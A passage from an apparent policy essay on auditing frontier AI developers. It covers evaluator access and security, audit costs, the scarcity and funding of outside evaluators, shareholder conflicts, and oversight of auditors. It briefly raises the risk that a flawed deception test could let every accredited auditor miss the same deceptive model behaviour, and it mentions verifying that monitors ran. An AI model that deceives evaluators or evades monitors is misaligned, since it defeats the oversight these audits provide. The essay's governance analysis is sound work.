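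Hurel and colleagues recommend matching security measures to the kind of access, limiting how long access lasts, and deciding in advance whether the developer or the evaluator is responsible for each measure. This is better than a general rule for or against outside access. A second evaluator that checks whether a monitor was running may need only logs, and a developer should not be able to refuse it access to them on the grounds that model weights are too sensitive to share.

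### Money, expertise and shares

Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year. The largest developers can afford this, because $5 million is 1% of $500 million, the revenue threshold at which California treats a frontier developer as large. Automation could reduce the cost, but Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to spend some of the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

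The supply of experts is a harder limit. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of them as internal. The outside evaluations came from a small group of organisations that worked with multiple developers. Developers funded some of this outside work, and the rest of the money came largely from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Two evaluators with the same funder can still reach independent conclusions, but both could lose capacity at once if that funder changed its priorities.

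Strict independence rules would worsen the shortage. Many experts hold shares in frontier developers, and those with shares in a private company may be unable to sell them quickly. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let such people work under a lead auditor who has no direct holding, and recent employees of a developer work as subcontractors with a narrow task.

Letting people who own shares in the developer work under an independent lead auditor is a reasonable compromise for minor work, but it is risky when the conclusion depends on one specialist. If the only biologist on an audit owns shares, an independent lead does little to protect the biological findings. Apollo's rule of excluding such people is safer. When nobody else is qualified to do the work, a specialist without shares could at least review the biologist's evidence, even if they work at a university and have less experience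 with frontier models.

Brundage and colleagues hope that consortia and new entrants will increase the supply of auditors, and they want policymakers to monitor whether there are enough before requiring more audits.

### Who checks the auditor of auditors

An oversight body could catch careless auditors, but it could also become a new single authority. If it approved a faulty method for testing for deception, every accredited auditor might adopt that method and miss the same behaviour. Customers could treat accreditation as proof of competence, much as investors relied on the rating agencies that American regulators recognised.

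Brundage and colleagues try to limit this risk by letting auditors choose and adapt their methods within a standard process. They also argue that a larger and more varied group of auditors would make a single point of failure less likely. The body that supervises auditors should assess whether their evidence supports their conclusions, because judging them by how closely they follow its checklist would undermine both ideas.

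The proposal would give the government final approval of the body's standards. This would make the body more accountable, but a government could approve sound standards and never notice that the body applied them badly. The proposal does not directly explain who would recheck the body's inspections.

Their separate recommendation to fund public analysis of audits and auditors would partly address this. Outside researchers could notice, for example, that the overseer had never criticised an auditor whose clients kept having serious incidents. But at AAL-3 the overseer would receive auditors' unredacted reports, while the public would usually see only summaries. The researchers would need a sample of the full reports to tell whether the overseer had missed a problem, and giving them access would create another security risk.
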